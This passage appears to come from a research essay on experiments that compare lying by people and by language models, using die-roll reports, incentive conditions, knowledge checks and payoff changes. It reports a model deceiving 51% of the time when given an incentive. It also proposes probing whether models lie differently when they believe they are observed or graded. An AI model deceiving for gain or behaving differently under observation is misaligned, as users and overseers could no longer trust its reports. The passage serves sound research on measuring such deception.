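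A curve that differed from the human one would also be hard to interpret. A model that never lied, whatever the sum, might not treat gain as a reason to lie, might lie only for more than the largest sum offered, or might have recognised that it was being tested. A model that lied more than people do might give honesty less weight, or might not have understood that the report was supposed to be true.

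### Controls for a fair comparison

A fair comparison would start by giving people and models the same task, with the same wording and payments. One option is a recorded draw, in which the participant sees a number from 1 to 6 on a screen and then reports it. This avoids the question of whether a model has really thought of a number. The human figures would then come from recorded games rather than private die rolls. One such game is the one in Rennes, where lying fell when payments were much larger.

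Researchers comparing models with people would need both real and hypothetical payments. People could play for cash and also answer hypothetical questions about $1,000 or $100,000. A model could report numbers that determine a real payment to a user or charity. The researchers should also test advice and action separately in both people and models, since a person who would lie for $50 might still tell a friend not to.

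Experiments on language models need a version with no reward. In the charity experiment, half the numbers would be even by chance, but the model always chose 7 when there was no offer, so chance would have been the wrong baseline. The paired tasks in DecepEval solve this problem by changing only the inducement.

Researchers also have to check that the model knows the truth, or they will count mistakes as lies. Xu and colleagues give the model the relevant facts, for example in an explicit message that a file doesn't exist. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) verifies the model's knowledge as part of its method, and finds that its base model has a deception rate of 51% when it has an incentive to deceive (95% interval: 44% to 58%).

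Small changes in presentation can also alter a model's choices. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) found that swapping the order of two actions lowered one model's cooperation rate by 58 percentage points. Yuan and colleagues found that models tended to favour the last option. Researchers should therefore present each dilemma in several wordings and with the options in both orders.

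The analysis then has to allow for answers to the same wording resembling one another. If there are $n$ answers in total, $m$ answers to each wording, and a share $\rho$ of the variation comes from the wording, the number of independent answers they are worth is

$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m - 1)\rho}$$

With 50 wordings, 20 answers to each, and a correlation of $\rho = 0.5$ between answers to the same wording, the thousand answers give about as much information as 95 independent ones. They also all come from one model, so a claim about models in general requires testing many models, preferably from different developers.

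Researchers can test whether a model is repeating known results by changing the payoffs so that the familiar answer is no longer the most profitable. Bin Tareaf did this with the ultimatum game by giving responders 40 points out of 100 if they rejected an offer. Responders then did best by rejecting any offer below 40, but only one of the twelve models used that cutoff. Researchers could change a die game in the same way by paying the most for a 2. A model that still over-reported sixes would be repeating the known result rather than responding to the payoffs.

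Researchers could also test a model's motive for lying by varying whether it believes it is being observed, what it believes its grader rewards, and who benefits from the lie. DoubleBind already includes questions in which a true answer would lead someone to cut the power to a hospital. These could show whether a model treats harm to others differently from a financial loss. Researchers could also use the tests for Anna and Ben, letting the model earn the same reward honestly through a longer task or correct a false report later without lowering its score.
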